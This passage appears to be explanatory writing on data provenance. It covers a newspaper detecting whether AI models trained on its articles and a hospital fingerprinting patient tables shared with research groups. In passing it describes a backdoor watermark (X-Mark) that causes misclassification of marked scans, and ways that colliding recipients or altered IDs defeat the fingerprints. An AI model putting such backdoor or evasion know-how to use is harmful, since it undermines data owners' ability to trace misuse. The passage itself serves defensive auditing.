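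The newspaper could also put a hidden string in its pages. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) repeats a mark about once every 32 words, or about 20 times in a 640-word article. For its largest model, it used 100 documents per mark, as many as this newspaper publishes in half a day. But those models were fine-tuned on the marked text, and pretraining dilutes such text far more.

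A new string every day would show when a company copied the site, but each string would appear in fewer articles. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments with green lists, the AUC after two passes was 1.00 when 1,500 documents shared two keys and 0.65 when they shared 16. The 1.00 comes from very few models, but it makes sense that detection weakens when fewer documents share each key. One string per quarter, in about 18,000 articles, is a reasonable compromise.

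The newspaper gives up control over who trains on its work, and it can say little about the articles it published before the first coin toss. It also needs the model's loss, so an AI company might have to agree to the test. Quotations on other websites can distort this test's results, as they can with STAMP.

If the model favors the published sentences between 49.6% and 50.4% of the time over a year's articles, the result is within the range expected by chance. That would be a sign of failure if the same model can reproduce passages from those articles, because the trainer has probably stripped out the summaries. A commercial sign of failure is that no company has paid or agreed to a test after two years, which means the newspaper has paid for 146,000 extra sentences without getting any closer to a fee.

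### A hospital and ten research groups

A hospital shares a 15-column table of 50,000 patients with ten research groups that have signed an agreement. The groups need usable data, which rules out poisoning and unlearnable examples. If the table turns up somewhere else, the hospital will want to know which group it came from. A mark that is the same in every copy can't show that, because tracing a recipient requires an identifier for each copy, as *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out.

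*NCorr-FP* (Šarčević, Rauber and Mayer, 2025) gives each recipient's copy a different fingerprint, a code of 128 bits in most of its tests. A secret key and each record's ID number determine which records to change, in which column, and which bit of the code to store there. The program then picks a new value that is common or uncommon among similar records, depending on the bit. To read the code, it checks whether each selected value is common or uncommon and takes a vote for each bit. With 20 recipients, it still recovered the full code correctly after 80% of the records were deleted.

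With about one record in 32 selected, 99.88% of the values stayed the same. At that rate, about 900 of the 750,000 values in the hospital's table would be wrong, and they would be hard to spot because they look plausible. Šarčević and colleagues tested the method on census data, where a wrong marital status does little harm. The hospital should not use it on diagnoses or doses, and should tell the groups which columns it has altered.

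Two groups could compare their copies to find the altered values. The codes are designed to withstand this, and the method reliably detected cheating by up to a quarter of the recipients. The drawback is that an innocent recipient's code matches the one in a leaked copy on about 75% of the bits, instead of the 50% expected by chance.

The fingerprint shows who leaked a table, but it can't be detected in a model trained on that table. If the hospital shared chest X-rays, it could use *X-Mark*, which gave a p-value of 10⁻⁵³ for a model trained on marked scans. But *X-Mark* is a backdoor, and that model misclassified every marked test scan, so a hospital shouldn't use this kind of method on data for diagnostic models.

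For models, the hospital can draw 1,000 patients at random for each group and leave them out of that group's copy. The list of omitted patients serves as the group's key and doesn't alter anyone's record. A model trained on one group's copy should have a slightly higher loss on the omitted patients than on the rest.

If the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, the p-value is about 0.0009. The hospital tests ten lists, so it should multiply that by ten, which gives just under 0.01. Many small medical models are trained for enough passes over their data to show a larger difference, but the hospital can measure it only with access to the model's loss.

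The hospital should use both the fingerprints and the lists. Doing so gives up 2% of each group's patients and some accuracy in the altered columns, and it can't stop a group from training a commercial model. If a leaked table matches its best candidate on only about 75% of the bits, the fingerprint has failed, because an innocent group would match just as well. This could happen if somebody has changed the ID numbers. The hospital would then have to match the rows to its own records before reading the code again. The lists fail if two groups pool their copies, since each group has nearly all the patients missing from the other's copy.
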